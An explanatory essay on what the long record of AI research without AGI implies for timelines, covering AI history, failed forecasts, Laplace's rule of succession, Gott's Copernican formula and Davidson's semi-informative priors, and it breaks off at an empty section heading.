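# What a long record of slow progress can and cannot tell us about AI timelines

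## The argument from slow progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) dates as a field of research from 1956, when a small group of mathematicians and computer scientists held a summer workshop on it at Dartmouth College. They hoped to build machines with the full range of human mental abilities. That goal is now called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of ability, usually AGI. One common argument about timelines is that AGI is probably still far away, because people have tried and failed to build it since 1956 and have often wrongly promised success within a couple of decades.

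The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the argument in full in *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”* (2018). He wrote that thousands of researchers had spent at least a million person-years on the problem over 62 years, and that "We are not close to figuring it out." To readers who thought recent successes had changed this, he replied, "It always seems very close to people just entering the field." The physicist David Deutsch went further, writing that the field had made "no progress whatever during the entire six decades of its existence". The LessWrong post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes this claim and disagrees with it.

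### The field up to 2010

In 1955, John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed the Dartmouth workshop on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Alan Turing had guessed in 1950 that sixty programmers could build a thinking machine in fifty years. That is 3,000 person-years of work, and by Brooks's count the field has since put in more than three hundred times as much.

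Histories of AI usually include two funding collapses, known as AI winters. The first supposedly ran from 1974 to 1980. American funding for machine translation had already largely stopped after a damning official report in 1966. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill advised Britain's Science Research Council against funding the more ambitious kind of AI. That same year, the US Congress barred ARPA, the Pentagon research agency that had been AI's main sponsor, from funding work without a direct military use. The historian Thomas Haigh thinks this winter never happened. His article *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) points out that membership of SIGART, the AI section of the main American computing society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Any cuts fell hardest on a few elite laboratories, whose members were also the most likely to write memoirs.

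Nobody seriously disputes that the second AI winter happened. In the early 1980s companies began to sell expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as a set of rules. The computer maker DEC said that two such programs, one of which turned customers' orders into working configurations, saved it more than $40 million a year. Japan announced a ten-year project to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with programmes of their own. Then, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), companies that had bought software to replace experts found that they had to hire new experts to maintain it. The Pentagon's research agency abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. A two-decade slump followed. By 2010 mentions of AI in English-language texts had dropped to less than a third of their peak and were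 still falling, and no Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, had gone to AI since 1994.

Some of this was a matter of labels. Research on neural networks, which revived AI in the 2010s, continued through the slump under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition. Anyone who judged the field in 2010 only by work labeled AI would have missed this research.

### Three different records

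The argument conflates three facts about the past that support different inferences: nobody has succeeded so far, measured progress has been slow, and predictions have failed.

Each year without success is evidence about how likely success is in any given year, but it gives no information about how much of the work is done, because it shows only whether anyone has finished. A tunnelling crew, for example, may have dug through most of a mountain without having broken through.

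The claim that progress is slow depends on a scale for measuring it. Someone has to judge how far away the goal is and what share of that distance the field covers in a decade. Dividing the remaining distance by that speed gives the time left, which is how the economist Robin Hanson arrived at an estimate of centuries. If the scale is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too, even if the field has been slow by every other measure.

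Failed predictions of AGI are evidence about forecasters, and may be a reason to trust the next forecast less. They add almost no evidence about the technology itself. Anyone who knows that AGI had not arrived by 2000 also knows that everybody who predicted it for 1978 or 1994 was wrong, so treating those failures as a further sign that AGI is hard counts the same fact twice.

Deutsch's sentence is about the record of progress, whereas Brooks argues from the years and effort spent without success. When a commenter on his essay suggested that sixty years had brought no breakthroughs, Brooks replied that there had been lots. Evidence of fast progress would therefore undercut Deutsch's premise but not Brooks's.

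### A bus that may not come

A problem about waiting for a bus is a good introduction to the terms that the formal methods use. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, gave students this problem. A tourist reaches an unfamiliar stop at 11:30 p.m. Buses in this city come punctually every half hour, but only 60% of routes run this late. If this route does, the bus is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight.

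The 60% and the even spread over six intervals make up the tourist's prior, the probabilities the tourist held before taking the record (here, the minutes of waiting) into account. The 60% comes from a reference class, a set of cases judged similar enough to supply a base rate. The tourist's reference class was all the bus routes in the city. Somebody who knew that the stop was in a suburb, and that only a third of suburban routes run late, would have started from a third.

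The hazard rate is the chance that the bus comes in the next interval, given that it has not come yet. Write p for the prior chance that the route is running, n for the number of intervals and i for the number that have passed without a bus. Then the chance that the bus comes at all is p(n − i)/(n − ip), and the hazard rate is p/(n − ip). With p = 0.6 and n = 6:

| Time | Intervals without a bus | Chance that it comes before midnight | Hazard rate (next five minutes) |
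| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11:30 | 0 | 60% | 10% |
| 11:35 | 1 | 56% | 11% |
| 11:45 | 3 | 43% | 14% |
| 11:55 | 5 | 20% | 20% |

So the tourist should grow more doubtful that there is a bus, but also think it increasingly likely that one will arrive in the next five minutes. This second probability, the hazard rate, rises because, if there is a bus, fewer possible arrival times remain.

AI has no deadline by which it must arrive, so a closer match is a stop without a timetable, where buses turn up at random at an average rate the traveller doesn't know. This is the situation in *The Bus Stop Problems* (2013). Suppose the average gap is either ten minutes or an hour, and the traveller thinks these equally likely. At the start, the chance of a bus in the next minute is about 5.6%. After half an hour with no bus, the probability that the average gap is ten minutes has fallen from 50% to about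 8%, and the chance of a bus in the next minute has fallen to 2.2%. The wait lowers the hazard rate in this case, but with a different prior the same wait could raise it.

Now suppose that at midnight the city starts an all-night service with a bus every ten minutes. This is a shift, a lasting change in the process after which the old hazard rate no longer applies. The empty half hour came under the old timetable, so a traveller who still relies on that half hour will badly underestimate the chance of a bus.

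### The failed predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to measure how well people have predicted AI. They had theoretical reasons to expect poor forecasts, since experts judge well when they get quick feedback on repeated tasks, and people who forecast AGI get no feedback. They used 257 predictions about AI that researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) had collected from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, and the year by which human-level AI was 50% likely if the predictor gave one.

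The predicted dates vary widely, and gaps of fifty years between them are common. Of the 62 predictions the paper classes as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 it classes as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed were distributed much like the others. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which did not fit the popular theory that people predict AI just in time to save themselves from dying. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise showed no sign of improving the predictions, that recent predictions quite possibly shared the faults of the failed ones, and that anyone using an AI timeline should greatly increase its uncertainty.

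Two of these findings have not held up. Grace (2016) reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the comparison of experts with non-experts relied on a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument, so the same person could appear on both sides. Armstrong then redid the count by profession. Among researchers who describe their work as AGI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The samples are small, but mainstream AI researchers do seem to differ from enthusiasts.

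A match between failed predictions and the whole set is a sign that newer forecasters behave differently from older ones. *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, by the research group AI Impacts, explains that predictions that have already failed are mostly short ones made early on. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predicted AI, one for ten years ahead, one for twenty and one for thirty. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed: three ten-year ones, two twenty-year ones and one thirty-year one. The failures are shorter on average than the whole set, though forecasters' habits haven't changed. For the whole set to match the failures, forecasters in 2010 would have to add at least nine predictions, six for ten years ahead and three for twenty. When AI Impacts directly compared predictions from before and after 2000, it found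 them much alike, except that all six from before 1980 were shorter than the median of thirty years, which would happen by chance about once in 64 tries.

After these corrections, the forecasts are still scattered, and some still cluster at around twenty years away. The clustering is weaker evidence against the forecasters than the old joke that AI is always twenty years away suggests. A forecaster who believed that AI, if it had not yet arrived, had a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year would give even odds of success within twenty years, and would reasonably give the same forecast after twenty years of failure.

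Muehlhauser (2016) wrote *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He read histories of the field and traced the famous predictions to their sources. The early over-optimism was real, and he puts its peak between 1956 and 1973. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines able to take over science would come in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994. Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers, wrote in 1967 that the problem would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

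But retellings have made the record of predictions look worse than it was. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. The line is often quoted, but just after it he listed jobs in which he expected people to keep their advantage. The most extravagant prediction, a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, comes from a 1970 article in *Life* that attributed it to Minsky. He denied having said it, and the article was careless enough to call Alan Turing "Ronald". A 1972 survey found more cautious views. Of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. The first group's forecast had failed by 1992 and the second's by 2022, but the most common answer, more than 50 years, has not been refuted.

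Muehlhauser also found that few experts discussed AGI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973. The collection he used contains only three predictions of AGI between 1971 and 1992, and the boom of the 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs. The broken promises about AGI therefore came largely in one wave, rather than in repeated waves, from a handful of people who knew each other and shared their assumptions. Fifteen failed predictions from such a group are much weaker evidence than fifteen independent failures.

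### How far to discount a new forecast

This record is hard to use to correct a new forecast because, until AGI arrives, every prediction of it that has come due will have failed, even if AGI is a year away and the latest forecasters have the date exactly right. The failures therefore cannot show how often such predictions succeed. Predictions that AI would *not* come soon were correct, but the database probably holds too few of them because, as MIRI itself noted, people who thought AI was imminent were more likely to publish.

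A poor track record is still a reason to give a forecast less weight. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AGI within twenty years at 50%, and a reader's other evidence suggests 15%. A reader who gives the two equal weight ends up at 32.5%, and one who thinks the forecaster knows nothing stays at 15%. To go below 15%, the reader would need evidence that forecasters are more optimistic when success is further off, and a database that ends before any success cannot provide it.

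AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* comes closest to measuring the size of the correction. It is a cleaned version of the same collection, with 65 predictions, and it compares public statements with surveys of similar people. In about half of the comparisons, the surveys gave later dates, with a gap on the order of a decade. This is a reason to add roughly ten years to dates volunteered in public and leave survey medians unchanged.

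Short-range forecasts can be checked soon after they are made, and recent ones have been far less wrong than those of the 1960s. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for benchmarks related to AI research was mostly accurate. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* estimated that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, a milestone predicted to take two years would take about three.

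How a forecaster reached a date matters more than the field's general reputation. Many early researchers believed that understanding chess would mean understanding thought, and some expected to learn fairly soon how the human mind works. Muehlhauser guesses that in the 1960s he might have shared their optimism after fewer than fifteen hours of study, but that more than forty would probably have led him to agree with doubters such as Claude Shannon. Shannon had signed the Dartmouth proposal, but by 1961 he suspected that AI might need a different type of computer. A new forecast deserves the full discount for the field's past errors if it rests on one impressive demonstration. If it rests instead on a trend that its maker has checked against later data, it doesn't repeat the mistake about chess, though it may well contain others.

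## Forecasting from an unbroken run of failures

Brooks's argument rests on one fact, that decades of research have not produced AGI. The oldest way to turn such a fact into a probability is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace developed from 1774 onwards. People use a rough version of it when they say that something that hasn't happened in sixty years probably won't happen soon.

### Laplace's rule

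The rule applies to a series of trials, each a unit of effort that might have succeeded. For now, a trial will mean a year of AI research. Every trial has the same unknown chance of success, p. Laplace treated all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first trial, which statisticians call a uniform prior.

For a given p, the chance that n trials in a row all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging this over all values of p gives

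∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1).

In the same way, the chance that n + m trials in a row all fail is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing this by the first result gives the chance of m more failures after n failures:

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

With m = 1, the next trial fails with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), so it succeeds with probability 1/(n + 2). More generally, after s successes in n trials, the next trial succeeds with probability (s + 1)/(n + 2). *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) also derives this general formula from an integral. An easy way to remember it is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real trials, then take the share of successes.

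Failures lower the estimate because they are more probable when p is small. The chance of 64 failures in a row is about 53% if p is 1%, but about 0.1% if p is 10%.

Laplace's own example was the sunrise. He counted 5,000 years of history as 1,826,213 days and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow. Zabell thinks this example may have brought him more ridicule than anything else he wrote.

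Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to AGI, which for him also had to cost no more than a human doing the same work. His start date, the date from which the count of failures begins, was 1956. That makes 64 failed years by 2020, and the chance of success in the next year is 1/66, or 1.5%. The chance of failing for another 16 years is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

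or about 80%. This leaves about 20% for AGI by 2036. Davidson did not believe this figure. He calculated it to show what was wrong with the method.

The same formula gives even odds of AGI by 2085, after 65 more years, and only a 6% chance that another thousand years will pass without it. So anyone who thinks AGI is many centuries away must be relying on something other than the failures.

### The length of a trial

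The forecast can depend on how much time counts as one trial, and nothing about AI research makes a year the natural unit. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates the problem with an imagined region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. A seismologist who treats the decade as one trial puts the chance of another ten years without an earthquake at 2/3. Her assistant treats each year as a trial and multiplies 11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21, which gives 11/21, or about 52%. Dividing the decade into N equal trials gives (N + 1)/(2N + 1), which approaches 1/2 as N grows.

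Ada and Byron have the same evidence but different priors. Before any observations, a uniform prior on the chance of an earthquake per decade gives a decade without one a probability of 1/2. A uniform prior on the chance per year gives it a probability of only 1/11, because all ten years must be quiet.

For AI, the trial length matters a great deal at the beginning and hardly at all by 2020:

| Length of a trial | Chance of AGI within ten years, as of 1956 | Chance of AGI by 2036, after 64 failed years |
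| --- | --- | --- |
| Two years | 83% | 19.5% |
| One year | 91% | 19.8% |
| One month | 99% | 20.0% |

The figures for 2036 are close together because 64 years contain many trials of any of these lengths. The figures for 1956 vary more, and all of them are far too high.

### A rule without trials

Sevilla and Erdil remove the arbitrary choice by letting the trials become infinitely short. Suppose that T years have passed without success, and cut them into N equal pieces. The next t years contain Nt/T pieces of the same length, so by Laplace's rule the chance that they all fail is

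(N + 1)/(N + Nt/T + 1).

As N grows, the 1s become negligible and this expression approaches T/(T + t). The chance of success within t more years is therefore t/(T + t), which is the time-based rule. For AI in 2020, it gives 16/(64 + 16), or 20%.

They also start from a different assumption, that successes arrive at random at an unknown average rate of λ per year. Somebody who has no idea of the time scale should make the same forecast whether they measure time in days or in years. Changing units multiplies every rate by some constant c, so the prior density f has to satisfy c·f(cλ) = f(λ) for every c, which only a density proportional to 1/λ does. This scale-invariant prior gives equal weight to every tenfold range of rates, however high or low, such as one per century to one per decade, or one per millennium to one per century.

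Those weights add up to infinity, so this isn't a proper probability distribution, but one observed success makes it usable. After S successes in T years, the chance of no success in the next t years is (T/(T + t))^S.

AGI has had no successes. With S = 0 the formula gives a 100% chance of failure however long one waits, because the endless range of tiny rates takes all of the probability. Sevilla and Erdil's solution is to add one success that never happened, which they call a virtual success. This changes the prior from 1/λ to a flat one, in which every rate from zero to infinity has equal weight. After T years of failure, the chance of t more is

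∫₀^∞ T·e^(−Tλ)·e^(−tλ) dλ = T/(T + t),

the same as before.

So the 20% depends heavily on the virtual success, which is an imaginary event. Without it, the forecast for 2036 is zero. With half a virtual success, which another standard prior in effect assumes, the forecast is about 11%. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that the virtual success makes low rates artificially unlikely. They warn against using the rule when the record is much shorter than the period to be forecast. They also warn against using it when there is good reason to expect a long wait, unless the record is long enough to outweigh that reason.

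### Gott's random moment

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott arrived at the same formula by a different argument, whose origin *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) recounts. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He saw nothing special about the timing of his visit, so he gave himself a 50% chance of having come during the middle half of the Wall's existence. At the start of that middle half, a quarter of the Wall's life would be over and 24 years would remain. At the end, three quarters would be over and two years and eight months would remain. The Wall came down 20 years after his visit, within that range.

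Gott published the general argument in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). The Copernican principle is the assumption that one's own position is not special. Let r be the fraction of a thing's total duration that has already passed. An observer who arrives at a random moment is equally likely to find any value of r between 0 and 1. The future will be at least Y times as long as the past if r is no more than 1/(1 + Y), so the probability of that is 1/(1 + Y). There is therefore a 95% chance that the future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. Gott took the human species to be 200,000 years old, so he calculated a 95% chance that it will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

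For AI, the thing that has lasted is the period without AGI. If it has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least t more is 1/(1 + t/T), or T/(T + t). Gott's formula is therefore identical to the time-based rule when there have been no successes. In 2020, the 95% range for the remaining wait ran from about 20 months to about 2,500 years.

The two arguments give the same result because their assumptions are equivalent. A scale-invariant prior over rates implies a prior over total duration D that is proportional to 1/D. Sevilla and Erdil's virtual success multiplies this by another 1/D. Gott's assumption that a visitor arrives at a random moment has the same effect, since a longer total duration makes arrival at any particular age less likely. Either way, durations longer than T get weights proportional to 1/D².

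The Lindy rule, a popular version of the same idea, holds that what has lasted T years should last about T more. It is named after a New York delicatessen where comedians discussed how long shows would run. Under the time-based rule, T more years is the median wait, so AGI is as likely to take longer as to come sooner. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signs of alien technology might last, instead defines the rule by the average, making the expected remaining life proportional to the present age. If the average remaining wait is exactly T years, the chance of waiting at least t more is (T/(T + t))², and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 36%. The time-based rule gives 20%, and its average wait is infinite because the chance of waiting at least t more years falls too slowly as t grows.

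### The dogs and the White Sox

Carlton Caves, a physicist at the University of New Mexico, objected that a visitor who knows a thing's age can no longer treat the moment of the visit as random. About half of all the things now in progress are in the first half of their lives, but this helps only with something whose age is unknown, and then it predicts no date. Gott knew that the Wall was eight years old, so all he could properly do, according to Caves, was start with his prior for how long such walls last, rule out lifetimes under eight years, and rescale the remaining probabilities. The Copernican principle adds nothing, so the forecast depends entirely on the prior.

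Caves worked out that the prior behind Gott's formula is the 1/D² above. He thinks this prior is reasonable only if one can't identify a time scale for the thing in question. The formula gives silly results when a time scale is obvious. For example, it would give a woman celebrating her fiftieth birthday a one-in-two chance of reaching 100 and a one-in-three chance of reaching 150.

Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. Gott's formula gives each dog a 50% chance of living to twice its present age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six dogs over ten years old that it would not live that long, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott could expect to gain $3,000 if his formula was right. *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (Physics World, 2000) quotes Gott's answer: "I don't do bets." *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves,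 2008) reports that all six dogs had died and that Caves would have won every bet.

Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, replied that the formula works for a dog picked at random, or for all 24 together, but not for a group picked because they are old. He also would not use it at a wedding to predict the length of the marriage, since guests come to see the beginning. He accepted that better information gives narrower forecasts. When Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, Gott's formula predicted that he would serve another 3 to 4,953 days. The constitution and the careers of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 226 and 2,796 days, and he served another 2,795. Gott said he used a scale-free prior because he did not know the scale, not because he believed there was none.

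Gott also pointed to the formula's success rate. He applied it to the 313 heads of state and government in power on the day his 1993 paper appeared. By July 2003, 312 of the cases had been decided, and the 95% range was right in 295 of them. This is weaker support than it looks because the upper limits are so high that almost nothing can exceed them, as Caves had already argued about similar tests. The formula's claims about long survival are a better test. In November 1999, when the musical *Cats* had been running for 6,263 days, the formula gave it a one-in-five chance of lasting at least another 68 years. It closed 285 days later, by Gott's figures.

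Caves's logical argument seems stronger. Anyone who uses the formula on a particular case knows its age, just as Caves knew which dogs were old. But the two positions are closer than the bet suggests. In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, Monton and Kierland defend Gott on the grounds that he meant the formula only for cases with no other information about duration. They describe a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and finds two of them, one that started erupting minutes ago and one that has been erupting for years. The visitor should surely expect the second to continue for longer. Monton had earlier criticised the argument in *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (Monton and Roush 2001), but later added a note calling it "mostly right" in the absence of other information. Caves also calls the formula the best bet when one cannot identify a time scale.

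Of the disputed cases, the one most like AGI is the Chicago White Sox's wait for another World Series win. In 1996, when they had not won since 1917, the journalist James Glanz asked Gott when they would win again. Gott gave a 95% chance that it would take more than two years but happen before 5077, as Glanz (2000) reports in *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything*. They won in 2005. Caves calculated that Gott's formula had given them a 10% chance of winning by then. Assuming that every major-league club had the same chance each year gives 26%. One win can't settle which method was better, but the second uses a relevant fact, the number of clubs, that Gott's formula leaves out.

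We also have relevant information about AGI, such as how long other ambitious research has taken. And people probably don't ask about AGI at random moments. Many likely take up the question because of a recent advance, in which case Gott's own exception for weddings would apply to them.

### Why the forecast comes out too early

A method's first-trial probability is the chance of success it gives to the first trial. For Laplace's rule this is 1/2. Davidson points out that, with yearly trials, the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. It would have given 95% within twenty years, the period Herbert Simon named in a notorious prediction. The time-based rule is worse, because when T is close to zero it makes success almost certain within any given period.

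People already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, so they could have seen that these numbers were wrong before any of the failures.

The 64 failures since then correct only part of the error. Someone in 1956 might have given AGI a one-in-fifty chance of arriving in the first year. Laplace's rule reaches one in fifty only after 48 failures, so this person's forecasts would match the rule's with 48 imaginary failures added to the record. By 2020 the total is 112 failures instead of 64, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 12% instead of 20%. A prior based on past projects could lower it further. The difficulty that people could foresee in 1956 and the failures they have seen since are separate reasons for doubt, and Laplace's rule counts only the failures. Sixty-four years is not nearly long enough for the difference to disappear, though after a thousand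 failed years the two forecasts for the following 16 years would be 1.6% and 1.5%.

The uniform prior is also very sensitive to the possibility that AGI cannot be built at all. Laplace's rule ignores this possibility, whereas the tourist at the bus stop allowed a 40% chance that no bus would come. If somebody in 1956 had given it 10% and used Laplace's rule for the other 90%, then by 2020 the probability that AGI is impossible would have risen to 88%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 2.4%. The rise is this large because the rule gives a run of 64 failures a chance of only 1/65. If the chance of AGI in the first year had been set at one in fifty, the same failures would have raised the 10% only to 20%.

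Sceptics who use Laplace's rule or the time-based rule without adjusting it therefore get a forecast that is probably too early, if the yearly chance of success has not changed since 1956. If that chance has risen, the forecast could be too late.

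## Adding what is known about how long hard projects take

Laplace's rule gives AGI even odds of arriving in the first year of research. Adding imaginary failures lowers those odds, and Davidson chose how many to add by looking at how long comparable projects have taken. He called the result a semi-informative prior because it uses some knowledge of past projects but none of how AI works or how far it has come. It is meant for someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only yearly reports of how much effort went into AI and whether AGI had arrived. If each trial is a calendar year, the information about effort doesn't affect the estimate.

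### The formula

Start with v imaginary successes and w imaginary failures, which need not be whole numbers. The first-trial probability is the share of successes, v/(v + w). Call this 1/N. After n real failures the share is v/(v + w + n), and dividing top and bottom by v turns it into

1/(N + n/v).

This is the chance that the next trial succeeds. Laplace's rule is the case N = 2 and v = 1.

With one imaginary success, each failure adds 1 to the denominator of the estimate. A traveller who knows nothing about a country's climate might give rain a chance of 1/2 on the first day and lower this to 1/12 after ten dry days. A traveller who had expected a desert and started at 1/50 would go only to 1/60, because ten dry days are close to what that traveller expected.

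The chance of several failures in a row simplifies as it did for Laplace's rule. With v = 1, the chance of success within the next t years, after n years of failure, is

t/(N − 1 + n + t).

Before any failures are observed, this probability reaches 1/2 when t = N − 1. A first-trial probability of 1/300 therefore means that in 1956 AGI had even odds of arriving within 299 years. Most people will find that easier to judge than the chance of success in a single year.

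Choosing N this way also solves the problem of trial length. Someone who thinks AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in the first 20 years should use 1/181 if trials are years and 1/2161 if they are months. The chance of AGI in the first ten years is then 5.3% in both cases.

### How fast to give up hope

The number of imaginary or virtual successes, v, determines how quickly failures lower the estimate. This is what happens to somebody who starts at 1/100:

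| Virtual successes | Chance per year after 50 failures | After 100 failures | Chance of AGI by 2036, after 64 failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1/600 | 1/1100 | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 1/200 | 1/300 | 6.4% |
| 1 | 1/150 | 1/200 | 8.9% |
| 2 | 1/125 | 1/150 | 11% |
| 10 | 1/105 | 1/110 | 14% |

Someone who starts with 0.1 virtual successes in effect believes that AGI is either very easy or very hard, so after a few decades of failure they conclude that it is very hard. With ten virtual successes, they are already almost certain of the yearly chance of success and learn little from a century of failure.

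Davidson finds both reactions unreasonable. If the yearly chance of success was 1/100, there was a 61% chance that the first 50 years would all fail, so their failure shouldn't cut the estimate to a sixth of its value. A hundred straight failures had only a 37% chance, so they should lower the estimate further than from 1/100 to 1/110. He prefers a v between 0.5 and 1, mostly because the resulting updates look sensible to him. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed his work, also pointed out a connection with reference classes. A large v suits a project that closely resembles one class of past projects, all of which took about equally long. AGI loosely resembles several classes of projects that took very different lengths of time, so a small v suits it better.

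The choice between 0.5 and 1 matters less than it appears to in the table, because anyone who changes v should also reconsider N. Giving AGI roughly even odds in its first century requires a first-trial probability of about 1/100 with one virtual success, but closer to 1/50 with half a virtual success. The forecasts for 2036 are then 8.9% and 8.0%. The difference is much larger in the distant future. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance that AGI takes more than 10,000 years is 3% with one virtual success and 12% with half a virtual success. All the figures below use one virtual success.

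### Four reference classes

The remaining value, N, matters most. Davidson estimated it from four reference classes, and he describes the argument from each as fairly weak. He thinks a reasonable person's numbers could be higher or lower than his by a factor of three or more.

He puts most trust in the class of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 such successes, which took a median of 75 years. That median alone would give a first-trial probability of 1/76, but the list leaves out projects that failed, and AGI may be harder than most. His conservative estimate is therefore a 25% chance in the first hundred years, which gives a first-trial probability of 1/300, and his optimistic one is 50% in the first fifty, which gives 1/50. He also argues that, given science's strong record, nobody should have given such a field less than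 about a 3% chance of reaching a central aim within a century, which sets a lower limit of 1/3000.

Inventions that transformed work and society provide an upper limit on AGI's first-trial probability. People often doubt that AGI is coming because its effects would be so large, and this reference class gives a way to quantify that doubt. Davidson assumes that two such transformations have happened in history, and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. AGI is less likely than a transformation of some kind, so its first-trial probability should be below 1/130. He calls this class somewhat informative. It has very few members, and perhaps none had effects as large as AGI's would be.

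Another upper limit comes from technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. If we give AGI a fair chance because a serious field is working on it, we should do the same for other technologies in that position, and together those chances shouldn't imply a revolution every few years. Davidson supposes that there were ten such potentially transformative projects and expects fewer than 0.5 of them to succeed within a decade. From this he gets a limit of 1/100, or 1/300 if he expects fewer than 0.25. A project that started at 1/100 a year and failed for a century would be down to 1/200 a year, and ten of those would produce about 0.5 successes in a decade. He considers the check highly relevant in principle but puts very little trust in the numbers.

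The best data come from mathematics. AI Impacts found that an open, notable conjecture had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year. Davidson trusts this reference class least, because he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

The four classes do not agree. The optimistic 1/50 is above both upper limits, and the lower limit is a tenth of the central estimate. Davidson did not combine them with a formula. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and said that if he had to pick one number it would be about 1/300, perhaps higher. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the framework, rightly stresses how much depends on the choice of classes. (It also gives his first-trial probability as 4%. That is his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036, using yearly trials. The first-trial probability is 0.3%.)

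Reviewers suggested other reference classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, and the time from the first idea of a technology to a working version, as with flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Davidson did not work out what numbers these would give. A class with a typical wait of 2,000 years would support a first-trial probability of about 1/2000, and so a 0.8% chance of AGI by 2036. A sceptic can therefore get a very low forecast from the framework, but has to argue that AGI is more like flight as the Greeks imagined it than like the projects of modern science.

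Hindsight might also have affected the choice. The first-trial probability is supposed to be what a reasonable person would have believed in 1956, but Davidson chose it in 2021, when he knew that 64 years of work had failed. If this knowledge made 1/300 look more sensible than it would have in 1956, he counted some of the failures twice and his forecast is too low.

### What 64 years of failure change

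The formula separates what people could have expected in 1956 from what the failures have added:

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI within 16 years, as of 1956 | Chance within 16 years, as of 2020 | Even odds of AGI by, as of 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 94% | 20% | 2085 |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% | 2183 |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% | 2383 |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 3083 |

The failures cut the forecast from Laplace's rule to about a fifth, but they hardly affect a forecast that started at 1/1000. Someone who expected AGI to take a thousand years already expected the first 64 to pass without it.

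Very low forecasts therefore come mainly from the prior. To give AGI less than a 1% chance of arriving between 2020 and 2036, a person needs a first-trial probability below about 1/1500, which means believing in 1956 that AGI was more likely than not to be over 1,500 years away. Under Laplace's rule, failures alone would lower the forecast to 1% only after about 1,580 years.

This limits what Brooks's argument can show. Six decades of failure are strong evidence against forecasts as confident as Herbert Simon's, but very weak evidence about whether AGI takes two centuries or ten. The failures also cap the forecast in Davidson's framework. With one virtual success and a count that starts in 1956, the chance of AGI by 2036 is at most 20% for any first-trial probability up to Laplace's 1/2.

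An earlier start date adds more years of failure, which lowers the forecast. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.1% if the count begins in 1945, with the first digital computers, and 2.3% if it begins in 1650, around when philosophers started trying to describe rational thought as a system of symbols. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people were already trying to automate their work, gives 0.2%, but this treats a year in the Stone Age as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counted as only 139 modern years and the forecast rose to 3.1%. A later start date has little effect at this first-trial probability. Starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, gives 4.8%.

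### Choosing between priors

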